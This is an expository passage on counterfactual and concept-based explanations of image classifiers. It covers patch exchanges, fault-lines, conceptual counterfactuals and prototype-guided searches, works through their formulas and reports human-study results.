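A greedy search can miss the smallest set of exchanges that changes the classifier's prediction. Suppose exchanging only the beak raises the target class's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, while exchanging only the wing or only the tail raises it to 0.2. Exchanging the wing and tail together raises it to 0.6, but exchanging the beak with either of them raises it only to 0.4. The search exchanges the beak first, so it may need three exchanges when two would be enough.

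Goyal and colleagues also give a relaxed version that uses gradient descent. The entries of a, and of each row of P, become non-negative weights that add up to 1 instead of 0s and 1s, so the program can copy a fraction of a cell. A penalty on entropy, which is highest when the weights are spread evenly, pushes the weights towards a single choice. For the bird images, this version found the same exchange as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases, and the target class's probability was on average 92% of the best available.

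Changing the class took an average of 2.67 exchanges for handwritten digits. For birds, it required exchanging 7.4 of the 49 cells on average when the target species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar species. In an artificial test with a known answer, where each image had a single shape in a 3 × 3 grid, the search picked the right cells every time.

The explanations also depended on the alternative class, as expected from Miller's account of contrastive questions. When Goyal and colleagues changed the second image but kept its species, the most important cell in the original stayed the same 78% of the time. When they changed the species, it stayed the same only 42% of the time. This dependence on the alternative makes the method useful for examining mistakes. For example, the classifier labelled a red-winged blackbird a bronzed cowbird, and copying in a patch with a red wing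 spot, which was hard to see in the original photograph, corrected the label.

### A head for a pair of legs

The search can match any cell in one image with any cell in the other, and it keeps whatever raises the target class's score, so a wing need not be replaced with a wing. In one picture it replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, which Goyal and colleagues suggest may have been a way to turn the bird's shape around. The chosen regions were on a bird 97% of the time. They were near a marked part, such as the neck or crown, 75% of the time in the original image and 80% in the second, but the two regions showed the same part only 20% of the time.

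Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a term that favours exchanges between matching parts. A separate network describes each cell i of the original as a vector u_i and each cell j of the second image as u′_j, and the method estimates how likely the two are to show the same part:

L(i, j) = exp(u_i · u′_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · u′_k / τ)

The dot product u_i · u′_j is large when the vectors are similar, and the sum over all cells k of the second image turns the values into probabilities. A small τ makes the best match stand out more. At each step the search picks the exchange with the highest

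log g_c′(altered grid) + λ log L(i, j)

where g_c′ is the probability of the target class and λ, set to 0.4, is the weight on matching parts. The separate network learned from images without labels. The classifier's own features did this job badly, because training it to tell species apart also drives apart its descriptions of the same part on different birds.

Vandenhende and colleagues also take cells from several images of the target class, since a bird's pose or a branch can hide a useful part in any one photograph. To limit computation, the program first ranks all possible exchanges by L, which is quick to compute, and runs the classifier only on the top 10%. Across three datasets of birds and dogs, the exchanges matched parts 27% more consistently than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times faster.

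They argue that the extra network leaves the explanation faithful because the original classifier still has to change its answer. That requirement guarantees validity, but a search that discourages mismatched exchanges is less likely to reveal when the arrangement of parts has little effect on the classifier's answer, as when it accepts legs in place of a head. Fong and Vedaldi's smooth masks involve a similar choice, since they suppress patterns that do lower the score so that people can interpret what is left.

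### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their exchanges could help people learn to recognise birds. Each participant practised telling two species apart on nine examples and then classified five more from memory. The lesson had three versions, which differed in the feedback given after a wrong answer during practice. One showed the regions chosen for the exchange in the two birds, another showed a heat map from Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, and the third showed only that the answer was wrong.

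The participants were 26 machine learning graduate students, who completed an average of 6.2 sessions each. Test accuracy was 78.77% with the exchanges, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with no explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the customary 95%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%. Goyal and colleagues say the comparison with saliency maps needs further study. In a smaller study of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the exchanges and 61.7% without them.

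Vandenhende and colleagues report that people learned better from their matched exchanges than from earlier methods. But neither experiment measures how well people understand the classifier. A highlighted beak can help someone learn to tell two species apart even if it doesn't accurately explain why the network chose one of them.

### From patches to xconcepts

An exchanged patch, such as a bird's beak, shows where a difference matters, but the viewer still has to work out whether the classifier responded to the beak's colour, shape or size. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) instead explains the difference with "xconcepts", which are visual properties, such as stripes, that are each represented by a group of similar image patches. Its explanation, called a "fault-line", is the smallest set of xconcepts to add or remove so that the classifier changes from one named class to another. The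 term comes from cognitive psychology, where it refers to the features that people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that sets out the algorithm in detail, illustrates this with a picture of a goat. To change the answer to "sheep", the fault-line adds wool (a positive fault-line) and removes the beard and horns (a negative one). The user then reads that the classifier chose goat over sheep mainly because the picture lacks a sheep's wool and has a goat's beard and horns. Some changes need only one kind of fault-line. Turning a dog into a thylacine, an extinct striped marsupial, only requires adding stripes, and turning a toad into a frog only requires removing bumps.

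The xconcepts come from the classifier's training images in four steps.

1. The program takes the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly one learned detector responds at each position in the image. Akula and colleagues treat each map as a possible instance of an xconcept.

2. Grad-CAM then finds the maps that matter for each class and the patches where they respond. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in a map and takes the average:

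   α = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c / ∂A_ij

Here y^c is the score of class c, A_ij is the map's value at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The program keeps the patches with the highest weights for each class.

3. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the patches into groups and discards outliers. It compares the network's internal features for the patches and not their pixels, so two patches can end up together even if they look different to a person. Each group is an xconcept.

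4. TCAV, an earlier method for testing concepts, selects the xconcepts that are relevant to each class. It trains a linear classifier to separate the features of an xconcept's patches from those of random patches. The direction at right angles to the boundary between them, v, stands for the xconcept. The program then computes

   S = ∇g_c(f(I)) · v

   which is how fast the score of class c rises as the features move in that direction. Wheels, for example, should have no bearing on whether an image shows a zebra or a cat, so this step should remove them.

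For 80 ImageNet classes and VGG-16, an older image network, the procedure produced 57 xconcepts. It took about 37 hours on one graphics card.

### What it means to add wool

To find a fault-line, the program solves

min over δ_pred, δ_alt:  α · D + β‖δ_pred‖₁ + λ‖δ_alt‖₁

D = max{ g_pred(I′) − g_alt(I′), −τ }

The labels "pred" and "alt" stand for the predicted class and the target class. Each entry of δ_pred is −1 if the program removes that xconcept of the predicted class and 0 if it leaves it alone. Each entry of δ_alt is 1 if the program adds that xconcept of the target class and 0 if it doesn't. D is the gap between the two class scores after the change, but it can't go below −τ, so there is no reward for pushing the target class more than τ ahead. The other two terms count the xconcepts, and α, β and λ are weights. (An early version of *CX-ToM* says that the loss is lowest when the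 predicted class stays ahead by τ, which is the wrong way round. The published version corrects it.)

To see how the terms interact, suppose the goat score is 4 above the sheep score. Adding wool narrows the gap by 2, removing either the horns or the beard narrows it by 1.5, and a fourth change narrows it by 1. Let α and τ be 1, and let every xconcept have the same penalty.

| Change | Goat score minus sheep score | Total at 0.5 per xconcept | Total at 1.6 |
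|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Add wool | 2 | 2.5 | **3.6** |
| Add wool, remove horns | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Add wool, remove horns and beard | −1 | **0.5** | 3.8 |
| The same and a fourth change | −2 | 1 | 5.4 |

With the lower penalty per change, the program finds the fault-line in the example. A fourth change would only increase the total because D is already at its minimum. With the higher penalty, adding wool alone gives the lowest total, but the classifier still predicts goat. The formula penalises a failure to reach the target class but doesn't rule it out, so validity depends on the weights.

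The program changes the features of the last convolutional layer and passes them to the rest of the network, so no wool appears in the photograph. Akula and colleagues say they don't aim for realistic images, which are very hard to produce for so many different classes. There is no altered picture of the goat to look at, so a user can't check a fault-line the way someone could check the "chocolate sauce" explanation, by blurring the spoon and running the classifier again. The altered features may also be a combination that no real photograph would produce.

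The formula for the altered features is

I′ = A ∘ (v_predᵀ δ_pred) ∘ (v_altᵀ δ_alt)

where A is the original features and ∘ multiplies them entry by entry. Read literally, this can't be right. If the program makes no changes, both δs are zero and the product is zero, so the formula erases the image's features instead of leaving them as they were. The dog that becomes a thylacine has the same problem. It needs only an addition, so δ_pred is zero and everything disappears. A formula that adds multiples of the concept directions to A would avoid this, and some later methods work that way.

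### Can people predict the classifier?

*CX-ToM* reports a test of fault-lines with 150 people from a university's psychology pool, who had no background in computer vision, and 60 people who had trained image classifiers. Akula and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of eleven groups, with 12 non-experts or 5 experts in each. Every participant saw the classifier's answers for 25 images, usually with one type of explanation, and then predicted how it would classify eight new images without seeing its answers or any explanations.

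The main score, "justified trust", is the sum of two percentages: correctly classified images that a participant expects the classifier to get right, and misclassified images that the participant expects it to get wrong. Both are presumably percentages of all the test images, since otherwise the score could reach 200%. Despite its name, the score measures how well people predict when the classifier will be right, rather than how much they trust it.

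| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Contrastive explanation method | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Patch exchange | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines, chosen at random | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines, chosen for the user | 72.1% | 74.5% |

LIME approximates the classifier near one image with a simple linear model. The contrastive explanation method looks for small sets of features whose presence or absence justifies the label. Random guessing would have scored 6.6%.

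Participants also rated the explanations from 0 to 9. For usefulness, non-experts gave randomly chosen fault-lines 6.6, patch exchange 3.1 and LIME 4.2. Experts gave fault-lines 4.9 and patch exchange 3.9. When Akula and colleagues asked people directly how much they trusted the classifier, the groups that saw Grad-CAM and two other kinds of heat map reported less trust than the group with no explanation.

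The result for non-experts is fairly strong. Each group had twelve people with eight images each, or 96 answers, so the lead of 18 percentage points over patch exchange is about 17 answers. For experts there are only 40 answers per group, so the lead of 6 points is two or three answers. But Akula and colleagues found no automatic way to filter out noisy xconcepts and fault-lines, so they removed them by hand, and participants saw better fault-lines than the algorithm would produce alone. The explanations may also have taught people about the classes, as in the bird study. Someone who learns that wool separates sheep from goats will better predict a good classifier's output, even if the classifier relies on something else.

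They repeated the study with two other networks, but with only four non-experts and two experts per group. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, non-experts scored 54.2% with randomly chosen fault-lines and 42.2% with TCAV, the best of the older methods. On PACNet, whose filters adapt to the content of the image, they scored 53.8%, compared with 41.5% for patch exchange. In another test, participants saw explanations from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly. The fault-line and TCAV groups both identified ResNet-50 as more reliable, with an average confidence of 7.7 out of 9 for fault-lines and 4.9 for TCAV.

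The last row of the table comes from a program that learns which alternative class to show. If the classifier labels a picture "woman", a user who doubts that it can recognise people learns more from "woman rather than deer", while one who doubts that it can tell women from men needs "woman rather than man". The program learned to choose through dialogues with 15 people, with a correct answer to a follow-up question counting as a reward. The improvement was 3 to 4 percentage points, far less than the difference between fault-lines and the other explanations.

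*CX-ToM* also contains a separate experiment in which 120 people saw a blurred photograph of a person and tried to work out, for example, whether the person was running or walking. They could ask where the left arm was, and the program showed a "bubble", a circle in which the picture became sharp. The experiment used a different underlying system, which detected body parts and combined them with a graph of how bodies fit together. People who used the bubbles later predicted this system better than people who saw only its answers or its answers with saliency maps (p < 0.01). The result supports fitting explanations to the user, but the experiment did not test fault-lines, so it is not evidence that wool and horns are good explanations.

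### Do the concepts match their names?

K-means returns numbered groups of patches, which people name after looking at them. One person might call a group "stripes", while another might choose "black and white" or "zebra skin". The examples in *CX-ToM* look coherent, with groups for the pointed curves on deer, the stripes of zebras and the woolly coats of deerhounds. However, the human study tested whether people could predict the classifier's behavior, not whether they would agree on names for the groups.

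Even if everyone agrees on a name for a concept, the classifier may be using something else. The direction v separates the patches in a group from random patches, so it captures whatever those in the group have in common. If every striped patch comes from a zebra, v may also represent short fur, strong contrast or dry grass. Moving the features away from v would lower the zebra score without showing which property was responsible. Testing v on striped shirts and on brown stripes would be one way to find out.

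One fault-line in *CX-ToM* changes the classification from deerhound to greyhound by removing woolliness and adding a black-and-white pattern. Removing woolliness makes sense, but adding the pattern is odd because greyhounds come in many colours. The classifier may have seen many black-and-white greyhounds in training, in which case the fault-line has exposed a real quirk. Or the name "black-and-white pattern" may poorly describe the patches in that group. The fault-line would be the same in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

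Clustering also loses information. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) treats clustering as a kind of matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of features with a few concept vectors and the amount of each in every image. Multiplying these together and comparing the result with the original table shows how much the concepts fail to reproduce. If the difference is large, a short list of concepts omits much of what the network computed, even if it is easy to understand.

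One direct test of an explanation compares the effect it assigns to a concept with the effect of changing that concept in the input. *LIBERTy* (2026) does this for language models, with tasks on screening CVs, detecting disease and predicting workplace violence. It uses structural causal models, which specify how the concepts in a text influence one another, to produce counterfactual texts and the correct answers. The benchmark scores each explanation on the size of its errors and whether it ranks the concepts correctly. Testing a fault-line in the same way would require a photograph of the goat with wool and without its beard and horns.

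### Finding the cause of a mistake

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, explain why a classifier made a particular mistake using concepts named in advance, rather than clusters named after they are found. They list 170 concepts, including objects such as mirrors, settings such as snow, textures such as metal, and image qualities such as blurriness. For each concept, they collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, then train a linear classifier on the network's features to find the concept's direction c_i. They drop the two concepts whose linear classifiers are less than 70% accurate on new images.

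For a misclassified image x with the correct label y, the program then solves

min over w:  loss(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + 0.1‖w‖₁ + 0.01‖w‖₂,  with w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max

Here b(x) denotes the image's features, t is the rest of the network, C is the list of concept directions, and w sets how much of each concept to add or remove. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Setting w = 0 leaves the image unchanged, unlike in the printed formula for fault-lines. If the network has mistaken a zebra for an African hunting dog, a large positive weight on stripes means that more visible stripes would have helped it identify the zebra, and a negative weight on polka dots means that fewer dots would have helped.

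The limits on w keep the changes realistic. The program can't add a concept that the image already shows or remove one that it lacks, and it can't make an image redder than any example it was given. Abid and colleagues call this "validity", although it is closer to what other papers call plausibility, and they note that *CoCoX* has no such limits.

To test the method on mistakes with a known cause, they trained classifiers on deliberately biased sets of animal photographs. In one set, every dog was in snow, so the classifier learned to associate snow with dogs and misclassified dogs without it. They built 20 such cases, each with five kinds of animal, and report that the method could identify the planted cause from a single mistake. They also applied it to two medical tasks, where clinicians confirmed the biases it found. Planting biases gives better evidence than testing whether people can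 predict the classifier, because the explanation can be compared with a known correct answer. But the method can only attribute a mistake to concepts on its list. If "snow" had been missing, the method would have given the weight to the closest listed concept, perhaps "white" or "outdoors".

Collecting 200 images for every concept takes work, and the person who chooses them may introduce biases. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, define concepts from text alone. They use a model that represents images and text in the same space, so it can locate "stripes" there without example images. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) applies the same idea to X-rays, where images labelled with concepts are scarce. Its method is also called CoCoX but is unrelated to the one based on fault-lines.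 Whoever writes the text names the concept, but its meaning then depends on the image-text model, and someone still has to show that the classifier responds to the same concept.

### Visible edits, concept graphs and minimal sets

Recent methods make the proposed changes visible. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) works out which concepts to change, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the edits one at a time. This needs no access to the classifier's internals, and people can see whether the edited image shows what the explanation describes. However, the diffusion model may also make unrequested changes.

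A list of concepts doesn't show how they relate to each other. A picture of a woman riding a horse and one of a woman leading a horse both contain "woman" and "horse", so no change to the list can turn one into the other. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) represents each picture as a graph, in which concepts are points and relations such as "riding" are links between them. The distance between two pictures is the lowest total weight of the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one graph into the other. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large graph. Comparing sets of concepts is fast, so *U-CECE* lets the user choose a level of detail that suits the data and the available computing power.

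*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses automatically extracted concepts to explain why a classifier predicts one class rather than another. Other work from 2026 looks for minimal sufficient and necessary sets of concepts, much as Kelly and Chockler did with pixels. Earlier methods that guaranteed minimal sets relied on constraint solvers, which scale poorly to large networks.

Using concepts makes the search smaller, because 20 concepts form about a million possible sets, while the 49 cells of a single bird image form more than 500 trillion. But to test a set, a program has to remove concepts from the network's features along the directions that represent them. A proof that {wool, horns} is minimal therefore applies to the two directions with those labels, and it holds even if the "wool" direction actually responds to the colour white.

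## Counterfactuals guided by class prototypes

A fault-line changes features inside a network, so it doesn't produce an altered image that people can inspect. Changing the input itself does, but the result may look unrealistic, or so similar to the original that the change explains little. Van Looveren and Klaise try to avoid both problems by pulling the altered input towards typical examples of another class. Their method extends an earlier one that requires only that the altered input resemble real data in general.

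### What is present and what is missing

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows two terms from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are "pertinent positives", whose presence is enough to justify the diagnosis. The sputum and chills are "pertinent negatives", which must be absent for the diagnosis to hold.

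The pertinent positives are a small part of the input that is enough on its own for the classifier to assign the same class, much like the region kept in Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game. The pertinent negatives are the smallest addition that changes the class, so adding them produces a counterfactual. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the classifier read the digit as a 5.

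To find pertinent negatives, the program looks for the change δ that minimises

c · L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂²

where x′ = x₀ + δ is the altered input and δ can only add to what is there. L_pred is the prediction loss:

L_pred = max{ f_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} f_i(x′), −κ }

Here t is the original class and f_i is the score of class i. The loss is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and −κ limits it just as −τ limits the gap in Akula and colleagues' fault-line formula. The L1 and squared L2 penalties, together called an elastic net, keep the change sparse and small.

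The last term uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, called its encoding, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that list. Dhurandhar and colleagues' autoencoder for digits compresses 784 pixels into 196 numbers. It has only learned to rebuild images like its training data, so it should rebuild other images badly, and the penalty is the size of its error. With this penalty, the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9 became much more pronounced.

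They also tested the method on a company's invoices, which a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered supplier but was for a risky type of goods. Its pertinent negative was the supplier's absence from lists of forbidden parties, since appearing on one would have made the invoice high risk. The search could have moved the invoice towards low risk instead, but that would have required a larger change. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted the pertinent positives for 90.3% and the pertinent negatives for 94.7%. They accepted the features chosen by LIME for 86.6% and those chosen by another saliency method for 88.2%, so the pertinent positives led by only one or two invoices.

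### Realistic, but for which class?

An autoencoder trained on all the data doesn't measure whether an input looks right for its new class. It might easily reconstruct Van Looveren and Klaise's imaginary house, which gained bedrooms but no floor area, because many houses are that size. An autoencoder trained only on houses worth more than £500,000 should reconstruct it less accurately, because few of those houses have so little floor space.

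They show the same problem with a handwritten 5. A search using the prediction loss, the elastic net and the autoencoder penalty changed the image slightly, and the classifier then labelled it a 3. The image still looked like a 5 to a person, and the autoencoder rebuilt it as a clear 5. It satisfied the autoencoder penalty because a 5 is an ordinary digit.

Van Looveren and Klaise support this more generally with a statistical test in their supplementary material, which compares sets of counterfactuals with real digits. When they pooled all ten digits, counterfactuals from a search with neither an autoencoder nor a prototype did well, because most still resembled the real images they came from. When they compared each set of counterfactuals only with real digits of its new class, the test mostly rejected those from searches without a prototype, at least for the digits with more than 200 examples.

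### The objective and the prototype

Van Looveren and Klaise keep all of Dhurandhar and colleagues' terms and add one for the prototype:

c · L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂² + θ‖ENC(x′) − proto_j‖₂²

The perturbation δ can remove things from the input as well as add them. ENC(x′) is the encoding of the altered input, and proto_j is the prototype of class j.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight for digits |
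|---|---|---|
| L_pred | The original class staying ahead | c = 1 |
| ‖δ‖₁ | Total change, favouring few altered pixels | β = 0.1 |
| ‖δ‖₂² | Large changes to any pixel | 1 |
| ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂² | Looking unlike digits in general | γ = 100 |
| ‖ENC(x′) − proto_j‖₂² | Looking unlike class j | θ = 200, or 100 with the autoencoder penalty |

They set κ to 0, so the prediction loss stops mattering as soon as another class draws level. (The supplement lists c as fixed at 1, but the paper says that the plain search spent most of its time finding a workable c, so 1 was presumably the starting value.)

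The program finds the prototype in four steps.

1. It runs the classifier on a sample of the training data and sorts the examples by predicted class. The true labels play no part, so a prototype represents what the classifier treats as a 9, including any 4s that it misreads.
2. It encodes every example and orders those in each class by their distance from the encoding of the original input.
3. For each class i, it averages the K nearest encodings:

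   proto_i = (1/K) Σ_k ENC(x_k^i)

4. It chooses the class, other than the original, whose prototype is nearest to the encoding of the original input. This is class j.

The average is a natural choice because it minimizes the total squared distance to the K encodings. K determines how typical the prototype is. According to the software documentation from Seldon, where Van Looveren and Klaise worked, a small K gives counterfactuals that look more like the original and less like an average member of the new class. In the digit experiments, plausibility first improved as K rose, because the prototype included examples further from the decision boundary. It worsened when the prototype was the average of the entire class, which also includes examples close to unrelated digits.

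Choosing the nearest class keeps the change small, but the user doesn't get to pick the class for comparison. Someone who wonders why a digit is a 7 and not a 2 may learn why it is not a 9. The formula would also work with j set to a class that the user picked. Even then, the prediction loss favors any class that outscores the original one, so the altered input could end up in a third class. Van Looveren and Klaise say that they couldn't control which class their counterfactuals ended up in. With the autoencoder penalty but no prototype, 2,819 of 5,377 counterfactuals became 8s and only 8 became 1s. When a prototype replaced the autoencoder penalty, 606 of 5,206 became 8s and 88 became 1s.

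### Data without an encoder, and data in categories

For small tables of data that may not justify training an autoencoder, Van Looveren and Klaise use k-d trees, which repeatedly split the data by one feature at a time so that a point's nearest neighbours can be found without checking every example. They build one tree for each predicted class and find the k-th nearest example to the original input in each. The prototype is the closest of these examples outside the input's own predicted class, and the last term of the objective becomes θ‖x′ − proto_j‖₂². Because this prototype is a real example rather than an average, it can't fall in an empty gap between two clusters, but an unusual example can skew the search.

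Gradient methods also need numbers, and a feature such as education has categories. Numbering the categories arbitrarily would make some changes look small and others large for no reason. Van Looveren and Klaise offer two ways to measure the distance between categories. One compares how the classifier treats the people in them:

d(v₁, v₂) = Σ_i | share of v₁ predicted as class i − share of v₂ predicted as class i |

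If the classifier predicts a high income for 60% of people with a bachelor's degree and 20% of those who stopped at high school, the distance between the two education levels is |0.6 − 0.2| + |0.4 − 0.8| = 0.8. The other measure compares the two groups' remaining features, such as occupation and hours worked, without using the classifier. It fails when a category is unrelated to the other features, but the first measure can then replace it.

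The program then turns the distances into one number per category. On US census data, the second measure put education levels in the expected order, from dropout to doctorate. An earlier approach, based on how common each category is, placed dropouts between people with bachelor's and associate degrees. During the search the number can take any value, and the program rounds it to the nearest category before running the classifier. For a 46-year-old with a high-school education and a private employer, the counterfactual changed his education to a bachelor's degree and his employer to a state government. The classifier then predicted an income above $50,000. A program can also keep chosen features, such as age, fixed.

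### How the search runs

Van Looveren and Klaise, like Dhurandhar and colleagues, optimise with FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). It takes a gradient step on every term except the L1 penalty, then moves each change towards zero by β and sets any change smaller than β to zero. With β = 0.1, proposed changes of 0.35 and −0.04 become 0.25 and 0. Ordinary gradient descent would leave thousands of tiny changes. FISTA also adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

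The program returns the step with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² among all those at which the classifier gave a new class, even if it isn't the last step. In Seldon's example of a 7, the first few steps turn it towards a 9 and the later ones make the change sparser.

### The price of plausibility for the loan applicant

The applicant at (1, 1) needs a score 2a + b − 5 of at least 0. Suppose this time that the prototype of the accepted applicants is (3, 4), and leave out everything except the squared distance to the applicant and θ times the squared distance to the prototype. The lowest total is then at

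x′ = (x₀ + θ · proto) / (1 + θ)

which lies on the straight line from the applicant to the prototype. The larger θ is, the further along that line it falls.

| θ | Altered applicant (a, b) | Score | Distance from applicant | Distance from prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1.333, 1.5) | −0.833 | 0.601 | 3.005 |
| 0.4 | (1.571, 1.857) | 0 | 1.030 | 2.575 |
| 1 | (2, 2.5) | 1.5 | 1.803 | 1.803 |

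The line reaches the decision boundary at θ = 0.4. The nearest grant without a prototype was (1.8, 1.4), at a distance of 0.894 from the applicant and 2.864 from the prototype. The more plausible counterfactual is 1.030 from the applicant, about 15% farther. The applicant would need about £11,400 more in income and ten more months in the job, instead of £16,000 and five months. This combination is closer to how pay and length of service rise together.

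A value of θ above 0.4 needn't require a larger change from her. At θ = 1 the search moves toward (2, 2.5) but crosses the boundary at (1.571, 1.857), and it keeps the valid step with the smallest change. With small steps, it returns a point just past the boundary. This may be why Van Looveren and Klaise found that a broad range of θ worked well on medical data. The prototype's pull sets the direction of the change, but the returned point is well short of the typical accepted applicant.

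Pulling the counterfactual toward the prototype can also change features that the classifier ignores. Suppose the bank's data include the number of children, which has no effect on the score. The applicant has none and the prototype has two. At θ = 0.4, the lowest total is reached when her number of children is 0.57, and an L1 penalty with β = 0.1 reduces this only to 0.54. The altered applicant looks more like the people who get loans, but anyone who reads the change as an explanation will wrongly conclude that the number of children affects the score.

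*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tested for this kind of error on digit images with random labels. Ten pixels in the top-left corner were coloured to match the label, so only those pixels carried information about the class. The prototype method changed the digits as well as the corner. Wachter and colleagues' gradient search did too, so prototypes are not the only cause. However, the prototype method's changes were about four times as large. A third method, which uses one network to both classify and generate images, left the digits unchanged.

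### Searching with one call per step

Sometimes a person can run a classifier but can't see inside it. The program then has to estimate the gradient of the prediction loss by changing each feature slightly in both directions:

∂f/∂x_k ≈ (f(x + ε_k) − f(x − ε_k)) / 2ε

where ε_k is a change of size ε in feature k alone. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, so a single step takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 calls to the classifier.

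The prototype term needs none of these calls. Its gradient depends on the encoder, which the person running the search has trained, or, in the k-d tree version, on the distance to a known example. The prototype also pulls the input towards another class, so Van Looveren and Klaise can drop the prediction loss and call the classifier only once per step, to check whether the class has changed. In their test, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds with estimated gradients and 0.53 seconds with the prototype and no prediction loss.

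Without the prediction loss, the input won't cross the decision boundary if the pull toward the prototype is too weak. In the loan example, any θ below 0.4 leaves the applicant refused however long the search runs. The classifier also has less influence on the explanation, because it only labels the examples at the start and determines when the search stops, while the data determine the direction of the change. The person running the search needs those data too, which an outside auditor may not have.

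### Digits and tumours

Van Looveren and Klaise tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took 50 images of each digit and ran each search three times with different random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each version of the objective. They averaged K = 5 encodings for each prototype.

To measure plausibility they introduced two scores, IM1 and IM2, for which they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit. If AE_i is the autoencoder for the counterfactual's new class, AE_t the one for its original class and AE the one for all classes, then

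IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_i(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′ − AE_t(x′)‖₂² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_i(x′) − AE(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. IM1 is low when the new class's autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual better than the original class's does. IM2 is low when the new class's autoencoder and the general one rebuild it in much the same way. The 5 that the classifier read as a 3 had an IM1 of 1.81. With the prototype term, the same 5 became a recognisable 6 with an IM1 of 1.04.

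Every version in the table also includes the elastic net.

| Other terms | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
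| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Adding the prototype to the plain search cut the time by 77% and IM1 by 26%. The autoencoder penalty helped when there was no prototype, but combining the two made both scores slightly worse. The simplest version with a prototype had the lowest IM1.

However, every average IM1 is above 1, so by Van Looveren and Klaise's measure, the typical counterfactual was still easier to rebuild as its original digit than as its new one. The prototype made the images less like the old class but did not quite make them members of the new one, as the loan example suggests would happen when a search stops near the boundary.

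The second experiment used 569 records of cell nuclei, which a small network classified as malignant or benign. Van Looveren and Klaise used no encoder here, so they found the prototypes with k-d trees. They trained on 550 cases and explained the remaining 19 with five random seeds each. Adding the prototype cut the average time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. Without the prediction loss, the search took 0.22 seconds and IM1 was 0.88. The 95 counterfactuals for each version come from only 19 cases, so they are weaker evidence than counterfactuals for 95 different cases would be.

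In both experiments the plain search gave the sparsest counterfactuals, but changing fewer features isn't always better. The cell data record three values for each of ten attributes, such as the average and the worst radius of the nuclei, and it would be odd for a tumour's worst nucleus to grow while the average stayed the same. The prototype searches changed more features, but they more often changed several values of the same attribute together.

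### Do the scores measure plausibility?

In the digit experiment, the search moves images towards a point defined by an encoder, and IM1 and IM2 then give better scores to images that similar networks, trained on the same digits, can reconstruct. The scores would therefore not reveal a flaw that these networks share. Two results suggest that shared flaws don't fully explain the improvement. IM1 improved more on the cell data, where the search used no encoder, and the statistical test on digits used the classifier's internal features instead of an autoencoder. But Van Looveren and Klaise define "interpretable" as close to the training data of the new class, and they did not test whether people understood the classifier better.

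Later work found faults in these scores, especially IM2. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) compared the scores of real MNIST digits from the target class with those of random images from EMNIST, another dataset of handwritten characters. A plausibility score should easily separate the two groups. IM1 did, but IM2 did not differ significantly between them.

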